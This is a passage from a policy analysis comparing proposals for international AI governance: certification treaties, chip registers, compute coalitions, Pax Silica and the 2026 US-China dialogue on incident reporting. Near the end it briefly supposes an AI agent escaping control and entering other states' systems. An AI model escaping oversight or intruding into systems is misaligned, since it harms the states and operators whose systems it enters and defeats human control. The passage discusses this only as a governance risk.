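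| García-Herrero and Dutta: division of specialisms | Shared computing power and a share in the group's bargaining weight | EU, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and India |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues: compute coalition | Easier access to chips and investment | United States, plus allies with power, land or capital |

Under Trager's design, an international body would certify that a state enforces the agreed standard, and the state would deal with its own companies. Members would refuse imports from uncertified states if the goods were made using AI. The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, works in a similar way. It can't fine anyone, but banks and investors become wary of the countries it lists. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF found in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that a listing reduces capital inflows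 by 7.6% of GDP on average.

That threat works best against a small country that wants to become a compute haven. If the United States did not join, members would have to refuse American goods made with the help of AI, which may soon be most American goods. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a machine part.

Belfield's plan needs fewer members, and the five supplier states in the table would be enough to start it. States would adopt similar domestic rules, an International AI Agency would set standards and check companies and data centres, and a treaty would stop advanced chips from going to states that did not meet the standards. A register of chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

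Inspections would take longer to set up. Belfield models his proposed AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 but had no standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s. He expects the AI agency to consist of American allies at first, without China. He acknowledges that importers such as Saudi Arabia could resent a system for deciding who may have advanced chips.

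The treaty would be weakest against the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and chipmaking machines if the US government failed to enforce the standard. But neither is likely to try, because Taiwan relies on American military support and the machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain American technology. The treaty would help the United States discipline other countries, but American law would remain the main constraint on American companies.

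García-Herrero and Dutta want a coalition without the United States or China. Their model is Airbus, in which several European countries each built part of an aircraft that none could have built alone. The EU would contribute its regulators, Taiwan its chip factories, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its experience with rules on cross-border data, and India its public digital systems. The members would pool computing power as a fallback, which would also make a threat to close their markets more believable.

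The EU plans to build up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. If the chips were Nvidia Blackwells, five sites would hold at least 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing power to users, serving the EU's 450 million residents would take about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The sites could therefore run an open-weight chatbot for everyone in the EU, though AI agents would need far more computing power. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues noted in June 2026 that construction had not begun.

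García-Herrero and Dutta do not resolve the problem of defection. A member that has built enough computing power for its own needs might stop sharing it and still benefit from the group's bargaining weight. They recommend that members agree on binding rules before building anything and publish comparable figures on how dependent they are. These measures would make cheating easier to detect, but the paper proposes no specific penalty for it.

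Phillips-Robins and colleagues instead want democracies to build AI infrastructure faster than authoritarian states. They propose a loose network led by the United States, without a formal international structure. Members might recognise each other's safety tests and adopt common rules on incident reports. The paper also warns governments against regulations that impose sweeping compliance costs on foreign companies. If a member fined an American developer heavily, its partners might therefore object to the fine rather than to the developer's conduct.

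### What exists in late 2026

The European Union is the only existing group of states with clear powers to inspect and fine AI companies. It can also act against its own members. In 2021, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary system for judges.

Ten countries and the EU agreed in 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. According to Belfield, the members include the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. The network lets experts compare methods and test models together. It can't enter a company's premises, demand documents or impose a fine, so its findings can be enforced only under each member's own law. Most members haven't given their institutes these powers.

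Pax Silica is an American-led group concerned with the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* lists nine countries that signed in December 2025: the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. It adds that India and Sweden joined in early 2026. It is an opinion piece, so it is a weak source for the exact membership. All of Belfield's five supplier states except Taiwan are on the list.

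ECAEF interprets the group as a system that gives countries access to AI infrastructure in return for political alignment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it remains to be seen how the group will work. Neither source describes any power to inspect a developer or punish a member. The group could still become the basis for Belfield's treaty, since its members already control much of what a developer needs, but they would first have to agree on a safety standard.

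The United States and China have gone no further than talking. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on what they call "super intelligence" and a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether the planned exchange took place.

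As far as is known, the agreement does not allow either country to inspect or sanction anything in the other. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Without that requirement, American officials might learn about an escaped agent from the newspapers and have little to tell Beijing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

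### Whether host states can act without Washington and Beijing

Optimists about coalitions can point out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. The Economist argues that countries could offer data centres in return for a promise of the same models Americans get, and that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can bargain with their positions in the chip industry. And the EU has applied its data protection law to American companies since 2018 without needing Washington's agreement.

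Sceptics reply that the two largest AI powers can ignore everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, showing that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. The fifty top-ranked models all come from those two countries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Economist that if America sets up its own system, the rest of the world will sign up to it.

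The global minimum tax offers evidence both for and against acting together. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15% tax. To deter defection, they allowed other members to collect the difference if a company's home state taxed it too little. The United States later objected to this rule, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used it. In June 2025 the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the rule. But a country can still charge American companies the minimum tax on profits they earn there.

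An AI coalition would probably face a similar limit. Its members could impose rules on the models that developers sell to their residents, because each state controls access to its own market. They would find it much harder to regulate models that a company uses only inside its American offices if the US government objected, even if the company would lose more profit by refusing than by complying. A coalition would also have little leverage over a Chinese developer that gives its model away.

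Woodward and Rogoyski's study helps show what smaller states can control themselves. They estimate that a state starting with almost nothing could build data centres to run AI for its government and essential services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million, and a team to evaluate models costs tens of millions a year. The state should keep its own copy of the model's weights, because a website offering them could disappear. It also needs machines to run the model. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

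No such state can train models as fast as the leaders or guarantee its continued access to American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski think even the UK's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic. They advise dependent states to negotiate for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand and exceptions for allies. A group of states has more to offer than one state alone, but its members must agree on what they want before the United States makes one of them a separate offer.

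A group of states could sensibly start by demanding incident reports from developers. Developers could send a report within 72 hours to every member state whose systems an AI agent had entered, which would be a small burden. A state that left the group would stop receiving the reports, so it would have less reason to leave than it would under a rule that makes models safer for everyone, including states outside the group.
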